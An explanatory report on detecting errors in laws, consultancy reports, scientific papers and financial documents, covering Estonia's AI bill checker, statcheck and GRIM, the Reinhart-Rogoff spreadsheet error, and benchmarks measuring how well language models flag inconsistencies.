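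For each bill, a language model looks for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended legal consequences. It sorts them under logic, impact and systematic coherence, and rates how serious each one is. The ratings come from a very simple prompt, and no human reviews them. Ilves admitted that some of the "high risk" flags were "very pedantic". Members of parliament may stop reading the reports if they keep finding trivial errors, such as misplaced commas, marked as high risk.

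The first version also had less information than the chatbots in Ilves's test, because it read only the draft bills, while Claude and Gemini had received the existing law as well. Many bills consist of instructions to change a few words in an earlier act, and their effect is hard to judge without that act. Ilves wanted to add the full body of Estonian law but noted that bills do not correspond one-to-one to existing laws. The tool might still have caught the gambling error from the difference between the provisions for 2026 and those for later years, but the article reports no such test.

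Officials told Ilves that they had used the tool to find and correct new errors in bills they were working on. This is better evidence than the original test because nobody knew about those errors beforehand. But without the number of errors or false flags, it can't be used to calculate the tool's recall or precision. AInauten, summarizing the WIRED story, reports that Estonia is now using AI to look for legal errors before bills become law, and comments that the accuracy still looks unproven.

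*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) overstates the evidence by implying that Apsakaleidja found the casino error, but Ilves built the tool after the error was found. In the same article, Prime Minister Kristen Michal says he has encouraged parliament to consider AI tools for avoiding mistakes. From October 2026, Ilves leads public-sector AI adoption at the Eesti.ai council, according to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026).

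Another program, LawVM, checks existing Estonian law. It applies each amendment to an act in turn and compares the result with the official consolidated text, which should contain all the changes so far. LawVM's *Riigi Teataja correction* describes an omission that the program found in the consolidated Auditing Activities Act. Estonia's official gazette, which publishes the text, confirmed and corrected the omission. LawVM's developers describe this as one case, not proof that the program covers all Estonian law. LawVM checks only whether a text matches its source, so it would not have caught the gambling error, which was in the clause parliament passed. Ilves's tool looks for signs of errors in the source itself.

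### Errors in AI-drafted documents

AI can also add errors to documents. OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* summarizes an August 2026 Politico report on the lawyers who draft legislation for the US House of Representatives. According to the summary, congressional staff and outside groups increasingly send these lawyers bills written with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the drafts contain so many errors that correcting them takes longer than writing a bill from scratch. The summary is AI-generated and gives no number of bills or errors, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The lawyers are also catching errors before the bills become law, so the immediate effect is to take up their time. But with less time for each bill, they may miss more errors in all bills, including errors that people made.

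The role of AI is less clear in a dispute over a report on staffing for Wellington's city council. The council paid the consulting firm Deloitte NZ$435,000 for the report, which came out in November 2025 and initially claimed that the council had 330 too many staff. In September 2026 Mayor Andrew Little said that AI had written "large chunks" of it. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, lists several reported errors:

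- Deloitte included vacant roles in its count of staff.
- It overstated staffing costs by at least $21.5 million, partly by assigning every employee a full-time salary regardless of hours.
- It treated any role with "project" in its title as a duplicate.

Deloitte replied that it works with various tools, some of which use AI, but did not publicly address the specific errors. The headline of Cross's article states the mayor's allegation as fact. The errors don't prove that AI was responsible, since a consultant working quickly in a spreadsheet could have made all of them. The report's fine print stated that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions.

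Like the Estonian clause, the report's salary calculation applied a number to the wrong thing. An employee who works half-time in a job with a full-time salary of $80,000 costs $40,000. If a consultant enters $80,000 for that employee, the salary column will still add up. A checker that read only the report would probably miss the mistake, because finding it requires the payroll records.

Deloitte had already had to refund about A$97,000 of its A$440,000 fee for another report, written for the Australian government, after readers found invented academic references and a false quotation from a judge. The link to AI is firmer in that case, because language models are known to invent plausible references. Cross reports that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now far out of date.

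California is using AI to help estimate what bills will cost. Its Department of Finance reviews more than 1,000 bills and proposals a year, and in May 2025 it announced an agreement with the software company Authorium to reduce the manual work. *California will use GenAI to accelerate legislative bill analysis* (California Department of Technology, 2025) describes a plan for the software to summarize each bill, collect cost information from the public bodies it affects, and search datasets for background. The platform offered several language models, including Meta's Llama, and the state expected to finish the project by summer 2025.

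The announcement promises more accurate estimates but gives no error rate for the existing ones, so the department would need to measure that rate before it could tell whether the software had helped. Even if the costs were added up correctly, an estimate would be wrong if the software misread the bill. If it had summarized Estonia's bill as a tax on all remote gambling, which is what everyone believed it was, the department's estimate would have matched the summary and been wrong by about €2 million a month.

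## How often scientific papers contain numerical errors

Researchers have counted errors in scientific papers on a much larger scale than anyone has in laws or budgets. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, where authors report statistical tests in a standard format that a program can read. Much of it comes from statcheck and GRIM, two rule-based checks that don't use AI or need the original data. They work because some numbers in a paper limit what the others can be.

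### Recomputing a p-value

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .04". The t-value is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, here the 30 people minus the two averages calculated from them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below .05. The t-value and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program can check it.

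Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how statcheck does this:

1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for test results written exactly in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), as this one is.
3. It calculates the p-value from the t-value and the degrees of freedom. Here the answer is about .068.
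4. It compares this with the reported p-value and flags an inconsistency if they differ. Since .04 is significant and .068 is not, it would call this one a gross inconsistency.

Statcheck allows for rounding. A t-value printed as 1.90 could be anything from 1.895 to 1.905, but p would still be between .067 and .069, so rounding does not explain the conflict. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", rounding does account for the mismatch. A t-value of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

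Statcheck also allows for one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researcher predicted and usually halve the p-value. It treats every test as two-sided, but removes a flag if halving the p-value would resolve the conflict and the words "one-sided", "one-tailed" or "directional" appear anywhere in the article. In the example, half of .068 is .034, which rounds to .03, so the flag would remain.

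A program that checks p-values against the other reported statistics can flag a correct p-value of .04 because the researcher mistyped a t-value of 2.15 as 1.90. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research* (2024), a podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science, Michèle Nuijten points out that typing 1.5 instead of 10.5 creates a conflict that looks dramatic but may not matter. She is more suspicious when a paper reports p below .05 and the program calculates .06, because that tiny difference could mean that the authors rounded down to get published.

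### Averages that cannot occur

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, uses only an average and a sample size to check whether the average is possible. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their average as 3.47. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be too. Multiplying 3.47 by 28 gives 97.16, so the nearest possible totals are 97 and 98. But 97/28 rounds to 3.46 and 98/28 is 3.50, so 28 answers cannot have an average of 3.47.

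The test works best on small samples. If a paper gives an average to two decimal places, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits can occur with 28 people, so a randomly mistyped average has a 72% chance of being impossible. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more the test finds nothing. Brown and Heathers (2016) note in *The GRIM test* that percentages with one decimal place can be tested in samples of up to 1,000. The test can therefore also be used on many survey results. For instance, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

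GRIM can raise false alarms if its assumptions fail. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists two of these assumptions, that the data are whole numbers and that the sample size is known. In an invented example that opens Brown and Heathers' paper, 28 people have an impossible average score of 5.19. But 27 people could have that average, since 140/27 rounds to 5.19. If one person skipped the question, the average would be correct, and the only fault would be not reporting the missing answer.

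Brown and Heathers also accept rounding either up or down when an average ends in exactly 5 at the third decimal place. Their preprint's example is a total of 297 from 88 people, which it gives as an average of exactly 3.125, but 297/88 is 3.375. The total should have been 275. GRIM would not have caught the mistake because both averages are possible with 88 people.

### Half of psychology papers

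Nuijten and colleagues ran the program statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It could read 258,105 p-values, which came from 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Earlier studies of psychology papers had found inconsistencies in 45% to 63% of articles. One of those studies checked 49 articles by hand and found inconsistencies in 53%, so the figure of about half does not depend on the program.

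Although 49.6% of articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value, only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent, because a single mistake is enough for an article to be counted. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest error rates per p-value, 9.0%. Its articles contained 23 tests on average, so each article had more chances to include a mistake.

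Newer counts cover other fields. Etemady and Roettger, in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, used statcheck on 82,991 tests published in 13 journals between 2000 and 2023. They found at least one inconsistency in 49% of the articles that used significance tests, almost the same share as in psychology. For economics, *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (2024) cites two counts of "strong" errors in tests that researchers collected by hand, one from the journal *Research Policy* and the other from three leading economics journals.

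| Sample | Number of tests | Kind of error | Tests affected | Articles affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, eight journals | 258,105 | Any inconsistency | 9.7% | 49.6% |
| Psychology, eight journals | 258,105 | Gross inconsistency | 1.4% | 12.9% |
| Economics, *Research Policy* | About 6,000 | Strong error | 1.4% | 25% |
| Economics, three leading journals | About 30,000 | Strong error | 0.5% | 21.6% |

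The last row shows that a low error rate per test can still leave many articles with errors. If each test had an independent 0.5% chance of a strong error, an article with 50 tests would have a 22% chance of containing at least one. The higher share of articles in economics therefore doesn't mean that economists are more careless than psychologists.

GRIM gives a similar result on a much smaller sample. Brown and Heathers searched three psychology journals for recent articles containing the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale. Of the 260 they examined, 71 had data that GRIM could test. Of those, 36 had at least one apparently impossible average, and 16 had several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine articles contained at least one real reporting error, and two needed extensive corrections. This is good evidence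 that GRIM's flags are usually right, although they might have been wrong more often in the 12 articles whose data was not provided.

Most of the errors that statcheck finds do not change a conclusion, but those that do tend to make results look significant. In Nuijten and colleagues' sample, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Some authors may round p-values down on purpose, as about 20% of psychologists admitted doing in an earlier survey. Others may check a result less carefully when they hoped for it. Journals may also be more likely to accept a paper if an accidental error makes a result significant. These rates are compatible with all three explanations. In the same sample, error rates did not rise between 1985 and 2013, and in some journals they fell.

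All these studies look for a few narrow kinds of error. Researchers have since used GPT-5 to count a wider range of mistakes.

### Disputes about statcheck

The main criticism of statcheck is that it flags correct results. Researchers who run many tests on the same data will get some significant results by chance, so they often adjust their p-values. The Bonferroni correction, for example, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If a paper reports five tests and one has an uncorrected p-value of .004, the authors may print .02. Statcheck calculates .004 from the test statistic and flags the .02 as inconsistent. If the authors had forgotten the correction and printed .004, statcheck would not have flagged it.

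A 2016 project used the program statcheck to scan thousands of articles, including some by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt, and posted the results on PubPeer, a website known for exposing data forgery. Schmidt (2016) reports in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that the program read 86 of the 98 tests in one of his papers and flagged 18. Four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms, mostly because he had printed corrected p-values alongside the original degrees of freedom, which was common practice. In a second paper, the program found one real mistake and raised 16 false alarms. The German Psychological Society demanded that the project delete its incorrect entries, but according to Schmidt, the project had not done so by May 2017.

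Two papers by one author don't establish how common such false alarms are. Nuijten and colleagues had argued that they were rare, since only 0.3% of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni". Schmidt found it in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his computer, which is not a random sample either. In a second validation study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), Nuijten's team conceded that statistical corrections are more common than they had estimated, but found that these corrections do not explain the high error rates in psychology.

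The validation study put statcheck's sensitivity (also called recall) at between 85.3% and 100%, depending on the settings, but Schmidt got 51.8% from the same data. Out of 1,120 tests, he counted 29 real errors that statcheck flagged, 19 false alarms, and 435 tests that it did not recognize, and he estimated that it missed 27 errors.

The two figures probably differ in whether they include the tests that statcheck could not read. If it missed five errors among the tests it did read, its recall on those was 29 of 34, or 85.3%. Schmidt's other 22 misses would then be his estimate for the 435 unread tests, at an error rate of 5%. The higher figure measures how well statcheck checks the results it finds. Schmidt's figure is more relevant for estimating how many of a paper's errors will remain after the check.

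His count also shows that 29 of the program's 48 flags were right, a precision of 60%. Precision was this low because real errors were rare, even though the program wrongly flagged only 19, or about 3%, of the correct results it read.

Statcheck's dependence on APA style limits it further. In an earlier comparison with a manual check, described by Nuijten and colleagues, it read 67.5% of the results. Most of those it missed were in tables or had another number between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried it on 187 short lines of text and found that a semicolon instead of a comma was enough to make it skip a result. It also mistook unfamiliar statistics for chi-square tests and calculated meaningless p-values for them. Böschen, who developed a competing program, made up the test lines, so they can't show how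 often real papers cause these problems and don't justify his conclusion that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. But they do show that a formatting typo can keep statcheck from catching a wrong number, and authors may wrongly take the absence of a flag as approval.

### Journals that adopted statcheck

*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* now use statcheck during peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024), part of Nuijten's research, compares them with two similar journals before and after the change. It covers more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics. Both inconsistencies overall and the more serious ones that affect whether a result is significant fell considerably faster in the journals that used statcheck.

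This is the best evidence that routine checking reduces errors in published papers, but the study calls it preliminary. The journals were not randomly assigned to use a checker, and those that adopt one may be making other improvements too. *Psychological Science*, for example, had already begun to award badges to papers with public data, which might also encourage authors to check their numbers. The study measured only the kind of error statcheck detects, so it doesn't show whether other errors became rarer. Authors may also have removed some inconsistencies by changing the wrong number.

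Other publishers have adopted the program, including PsychOpen, a nonprofit platform for psychology journals. A false alarm before publication takes authors a few minutes to deal with, but one posted on PubPeer could damage their reputation.

### Copying numbers into meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, and doctors often rely on it more than on any single trial. Its authors have to copy figures from each study, a step called data extraction. Finding copying mistakes requires comparing the copied figures with the original papers, which neither statcheck nor GRIM does.

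Data extraction errors are common in systematic reviews. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites an investigation of 201 reviews of the side effects of treatments, which found 1,762 errors in 10,386 extractions (17%). *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, who checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error, and in 70% of those, the combined estimate was wrong. The share of meta-analyses with errors is probably higher, because the researchers did not check the remaining trials.

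The errors seldom change what a review concludes. In another study, a statistician found errors in half of 42 reviews. All the data-handling errors altered the combined results, but none affected the conclusions. For the 201 reviews of side effects, recalculation meaningfully changed the results of less than 10% of the meta-analyses. This may be partly because an error in one trial has a limited effect on an average of many. Some mistakes can still be serious. For example, confusing a standard deviation with a standard error can make a small trial look far more precise than it was.

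### The spreadsheet that left out five countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which compared economic growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of public debt. For 1946 to 2009, they reported average growth of −0.1% a year when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with about 3% to 4% at lower levels. Politicians who wanted to cut government spending widely cited the paper. A 2013 budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

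Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the results from the public data, so they asked for the original spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark out of the averages.

The spreadsheet error became famous, but other decisions had a larger effect. The economists had left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also gave every country the same weight regardless of how long its debt had been high. New Zealand's single remaining year, with growth of −7.6%, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years at an average of 2.4%. Someone also copied the −7.6% as −7.9%. Herndon and colleagues calculated what each step does to average growth at high debt:

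| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, with each year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| Those two and the spreadsheet error | 0.0% |
| All of these and the copying error | −0.1% |

Correcting the formula in the original spreadsheet would have restored only Belgium to the high-debt group. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, and the omitted years had already removed Australia and Canada. Adding Belgium, with 2.6% growth, to the other seven countries raises the average from −0.1% to about 0.3%, still far below 2.2%.

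Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admits the coding error and calls its effect minor, which the table supports. He defends the weighting as normal in international finance, because it keeps one country's peculiarities from dominating the result. He says he and Reinhart left out the early years because they still had doubts about the data, and that their preferred estimate was the median, which was close to the critics' figure. Herndon and colleagues accept that there could be an argument against giving Britain 19 times New Zealand's weight, but object that the original paper did not make one.

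A program could easily have flagged a formula that stopped five rows early, but only if it had the spreadsheet. The working paper's chart shows growth of about 3.4% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, while its appendix gives 2.8%. Finding that inconsistency would have been a reason to request the spreadsheet. Economists would still have had to judge whether the weighting was reasonable, and the weighting made much more difference than the formula error.

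### The missing zero in the black-plastic paper

In 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in household items made of black plastic. It estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209 from contaminated kitchen utensils. The US reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. The authors calculated this as 42,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult and wrote that the estimated intake would approach that level, but 7,000 × 60 is 420,000. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* reports that the study had led many people to consider replacing their utensils.

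*Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) corrected the multiplication and changed the text to say that the intake was an order of magnitude below the reference dose. A second corrigendum with the same title, published in September 2025 (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025), lowered the estimated intake to 7,900 nanograms because the authors had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier study of cooking with such utensils. The two corrections reduced the estimate from 83% of the reference dose to 8%, and then to less than 2%.

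The authors say that neither error affects their conclusions. They were testing whether black plastic products contained flame retardants, not whether the exposure was unacceptable, and their laboratory measurements did not depend on either calculation. They also point out that a reference dose is not a boundary between safe and unsafe. This is a fair defense of the finding that recycled plastic can carry these chemicals into products that don't need them. It is less convincing for a reader deciding whether to throw away a spatula, because the comparison with the reference dose was probably the most important number in the paper for that decision.

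The case also prompted projects that use AI to check scientific papers. The first error was easy to catch, because anyone with the dose and the body weight could repeat the multiplication. To catch the second error, a checker would have needed the earlier study and an understanding of what its formula measured.

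## How well language models find inconsistencies in financial documents

Statcheck and GRIM each test one kind of relation between numbers, while a language model can read a whole financial report and look for conflicts of any kind. To measure how well this works, Lovering and colleagues gave models the documents in their FIND benchmark and asked for a list of every inconsistency. For each item, the model had to quote the conflicting passages exactly and describe what was wrong.

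In one research paper, GPT-5 flagged an error in a table that listed the precision, recall and F1 score of several programs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower of the two. One row had a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 of 63.66, which GPT-5 flagged as impossible because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. The cause was probably a misplaced number. If 48.07 is moved two columns to the right, into the results for the next dataset, both of the affected F1 scores match their precision and recall to within 0.05. Another row in the table has a precision of 39.2, a recall of 39.8 and an F1 of 37.0, which is also impossible because the F1 is lower than both, but GPT-5 didn't mention this row in its explanation.

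### Millions of possible comparisons

A report with n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of numbers, so doubling n roughly quadruples the pairs to compare. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 8,825 numbers in the tables of Chinese auditor's reports. That makes about 39 million pairs, but only about 1,130 pairs in each report represent the same fact, as when a company's net assets appear in two tables. Sums are even harder to search for, because a total can depend on any group of the other numbers.

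Earlier programs looked only for particular figures. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes KPI-Check, a system for German reports. It links figures in the text to the same figures in the balance sheet, then compares their values, allowing for units such as millions.

CoFiTCheck, the program that Pang and colleagues built, works on all the tables in a document and goes from a coarse search to a fine one:

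1. A small language model reads each table and converts every number in it into a vector, a list of values that represents what the number means. Training gives similar vectors to figures that stand for the same fact.
2. The program keeps only the pairs with similar vectors. A search index finds them without comparing every possible pair.
3. A larger model reads the tables behind each remaining pair and decides whether the two figures stand for the same fact. The program hides the numbers themselves from this model. Otherwise the model could match figures simply because they were equal, and it would miss the unequal pairs that an auditor is looking for.
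4. An ordinary rule can then compare the values in each matched pair and flag any that differ.

The filtering in the second step makes the method practical. With it, the program took 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards. Pang and colleagues estimate that the larger model would need almost 13 days per document if it judged every pair. However, any true match that the filter discards never reaches the larger model.

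The best version had F1 scores of 87% on auditor's reports, 90% on share prospectuses and 92% on annual reports. On a separate test of 1,000 pairs, its larger model scored 91%, compared with 77% for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that had no special training for the task. (The paper contains a small natural error here. It gives the share of wrong matches as 22.6% for o1 and 8.6% for its own model. It defines this share as 100% minus precision, but both numbers are 100% minus F1. The correct figures are 23.2% and 10.0%.)

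These scores measure how well the program matches figures, not how many errors it finds. At the published rates, it would match about 1,120 pairs in an average auditor's report, about 140 of them wrongly. Each wrong match would produce a false flag unless the two figures happened to be equal. The program would also miss about 150 pairs that belong together. It can check only figures that appear more than once, and Pang and colleagues report that these make up just over 20% of the numerical facts in such documents. Still, they report that AutoCheck, an earlier program with an F1 of only 75% on auditor's reports, reduced the hours people spent on auditing by 52% to 68%.

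### Planted errors in FIND

CoFiTCheck looks for one kind of conflict in one kind of document, while FIND covers a wider range. FIND's test set has 375 documents, 75 from each of five sources: reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, S&P reports on planned bond deals, companies' quarterly reports to the SEC, municipal bond disclosures, and nonfiction books. Another 125 documents are for development. Half of the documents are longer than about 60 pages, or 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Each planted error took about two hours to create, annotate and review.

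Only 204 of the 375 errors are numerical, such as a wrong sum. Another 108 are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table, and 63 are conceptual. In one conceptual error, a company lists revenue as a short-term liability even though it expects to record that revenue after more than a year. Models did worse on structural errors than on the other kinds, so they would probably have scored somewhat higher on a test of numerical errors alone.

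A model gets credit if any item on its list matches the planted error. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, checks for a match, and its grading agreed almost perfectly with that of human graders on a sample of 200 answers (a kappa of 0.96). The tested model's score is its recall, the share of planted errors it finds. Other flags aren't penalized, because they might identify real errors in the original documents.

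Lovering and colleagues, who developed FIND at Kensho, tested 11 models from 2025. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) adds scores for newer OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that five of the models found.

| Model | Labor reports | Bond-deal reports | Quarterly reports | Municipal bond disclosures | Books | Average |
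|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 83 | 49 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 88 | 71 | 61 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 87 | 67 | 73 | 43 | 52 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 85 | 72 | 69 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 92 | 83 | 84 | 60 | 63 | 76 |

GPT-5 found 64% of the errors and GPT-5.5 found 76%. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, also did slightly better than the full GPT-5. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current systems can probably find more than 76%. The differences between sources matter as much as the average to anyone who wants to use a model. GPT-5.5 found nearly all the errors in labor reports but only 60% of those in municipal bond disclosures.

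GPT-5's scores on the labor reports and the municipal bond disclosures differ by 44 points, partly because of length. The labor reports average 10,000 tokens and the bond disclosures 123,000. After accounting for the source and the type of error, Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens. They had cut off the documents at 105,000 tokens to save money, so on this trend length would explain up to 25 points of the difference. The trend is a correlation, and longer documents may be harder for other reasons. The labor reports also have only a few tables and simple analysis, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

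The scores may overstate how well the models would do in real use, for two reasons. Truncating the documents gave the models less text to search, but didn't remove any of the passages needed to find the errors for any model in the table. The experts also put most of the errors in the first half of the document. The relevant passages are 30% of the way through on average, and Kensho says models still handle passages late in a document poorly.

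Finding an error is also easier than quoting the right evidence for it. Lovering and colleagues separately scored how closely the passages a model quoted matched those the experts had marked, and GPT-5 scored 33 out of 100. This measure is strict, since it deducts points for small differences in where a quotation begins and ends, but someone checking the errors GPT-5 flagged would sometimes have to look for part of the evidence themselves. They might still save time overall, because GPT-5 took about a minute and a half per document, while experts estimated four hours for the tables in one long report.

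### Errors that analysts found in real reports

Tests with planted errors cover only the kinds of error that researchers choose to plant, so Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found natural errors. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 5 of the 45 (11%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 4 and GPT-5 with 3, but these differences are too small to rank the models. With so few reports, Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, which is still far below the 64% that GPT-5 scored on planted errors.

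The gap does not prove that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones of the same kind, because most of the errors in the 45 reports were in sums over long tables. The experts had to mark 19 passages on average to document one, compared with five for a planted error. To catch such an error, a model has to pick out the right cells, copy each number correctly and add them up.

Results were much better on another set of natural errors. Lovering and colleagues gave GPT-5 the uncorrected text of 25 research papers whose authors had fixed an inconsistency in a later version. It found 12 of the 25 errors, or 48%. These errors may be easier to find than most, because the papers' authors had noticed them themselves. Even so, the difference between 48% and 7% suggests that the kind of error matters more than whether somebody planted it.

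The 64% average is therefore a poor guide for a company whose reports consist mostly of long tables. Using 2025 models, such a company might have found only about one in ten of the errors its analysts would catch. Newer models may do much better, but Kensho's scores for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 cover only planted errors.

### GPT-5's other flags

Many of GPT-5's flags were unrelated to the planted errors. Lovering and colleagues had financial experts grade such flags in 25 documents from each of FIND's five sources. On average, the experts judged 52.5% of them to be real inconsistencies, with the share ranging from 42% in quarterly reports to 66% in municipal bond disclosures. They judged another 14% helpful for other reasons, such as pointing to a confusing passage.

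The documents evidently contained errors before anyone edited them. GPT-5 is therefore more useful than its 64% score suggests, because it also finds errors that the score does not count. But the score is less useful for estimating how many errors remain after the check, because each document has one planted error and an unknown number of natural ones. The share of all errors that GPT-5 found is unknown, and could be higher or lower than 64%.

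In the 45 reports with natural errors, GPT-5 found only three of the errors that analysts had identified. But in 25 of those reports it flagged about 100 possible errors, and experts judged about half of them to be real. Nearly all of those must have been missing from the analysts' list. GPT-5 and the analysts mostly found different errors, so a company that replaced its analysts with GPT-5, or GPT-5 with analysts, would miss most of the errors it had been catching.

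The experts' initial agreement about which flags were real was low (a kappa of 0.31). This has little effect on the 64%, because the errors were planted and nobody had to decide whether they were real. But it makes the 52.5% uncertain, because the experts settled their disagreements by discussion, and a different group might have settled many of them the other way. It also means that FIND's score is for clear-cut errors, while an auditor using the same model would have to deal with doubtful ones as well.

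The team's own paper contains a doubtful case. A draft stated that the best model found 64% of the errors and that even the best models "miss almost half". Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the conflict, since finding 64% means missing 36%. The team considered "almost half" a fair description and classed the flag as helpful, not as a real inconsistency, but other readers would probably call the phrase an error. It is still in the published abstract.

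GPT-5's flags were right more often on research papers than on financial documents. Besides the 12 known errors, it raised 196 flags on 50 papers about language processing, and two members of the team judged 136 of the flags (69%) to be legitimate. These papers were preprints, and some were not meant to be final versions. They probably contained more errors than the financial documents, which alone would raise GPT-5's precision. None of the errors changed a paper's conclusions.

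### Chinese financial documents

FIND has one planted error per document. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, which has 4,123 planted errors in 973 financial documents, or about four per document. Most of the documents are in Chinese. They are much shorter than FIND's, although the paper gives their average length as 3,785 words in one place and 4,545 in another. GPT-4o (2024) wrote the errors from examples that experts supplied, then screened them for plausibility. Five experts made the final selection.

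The errors fall into three groups. General errors include impossible dates such as February 30. Domain errors include calling a price-to-earnings ratio a price-to-book ratio. Reasoning errors include reporting 10.9% growth in the text when the table shows 5.7%. To get credit, a model must return the faulty sentence and classify the error correctly.

GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the models tested, 48%, while human reviewers scored 64%. But GPT-4o found more of the errors than the humans did in all three groups of errors, including 57% of the reasoning errors, compared with 44% for the humans. The humans scored higher because they raised far fewer false flags. About 85% of their flags for reasoning errors were correct, compared with 28% of GPT-4o's.

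GPT-4o's measured recall may be too high, because GPT-4o itself wrote and approved the errors it was tested on. Its measured precision may be too low, because the scoring counts a flag as false even when it marks a natural error, one that was already in the document. He and colleagues compared their benchmark with 50 real documents that contained 187 errors, so the documents in which they planted errors may well have contained natural ones too.

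F1 again fell as documents got longer, from 40% at 2,500 words to 17% at 50,200 words. Training on the task raised the score of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, by about 11 points. General training in finance was less reliable. Fin-R1, a model specialized in finance, scored 3%, while the general model He and colleagues compared it with scored 10%. Pang and colleagues' result also supports training on the specific task, since their small model beat o1 after training only to match figures.

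### Errors that rules had already caught

Wang and colleagues built FINAUDITING from natural errors that the XBRL Data Quality Committee's rules had flagged. The benchmark has 1,102 cases, with about 34,000 tokens of material each, divided into three tasks:

- **Finding wrong labels.** The model searches part of a filing for labels that the company should not have used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, did best, but it found at least one of the wrong labels in only 12% of cases.
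- **Classifying a faulty relation.** The model receives two labels and chooses which of three faults affects the relation between them. GPT-4o was right in 92% of cases.
- **Recalculating a figure.** The model looks up a reported value and calculates what it should have been. The best of the 13 models, Fin-o1-14B, was right in 14% of cases.

GPT-4o scored 92% at classifying relations but only 9% at finding wrong labels. The tasks have different rules, so the scores are not directly comparable. The relations task gave the model the location of the error and only three answers to choose from. To find a wrong label, the model had to search the filing by itself, as an auditor would.

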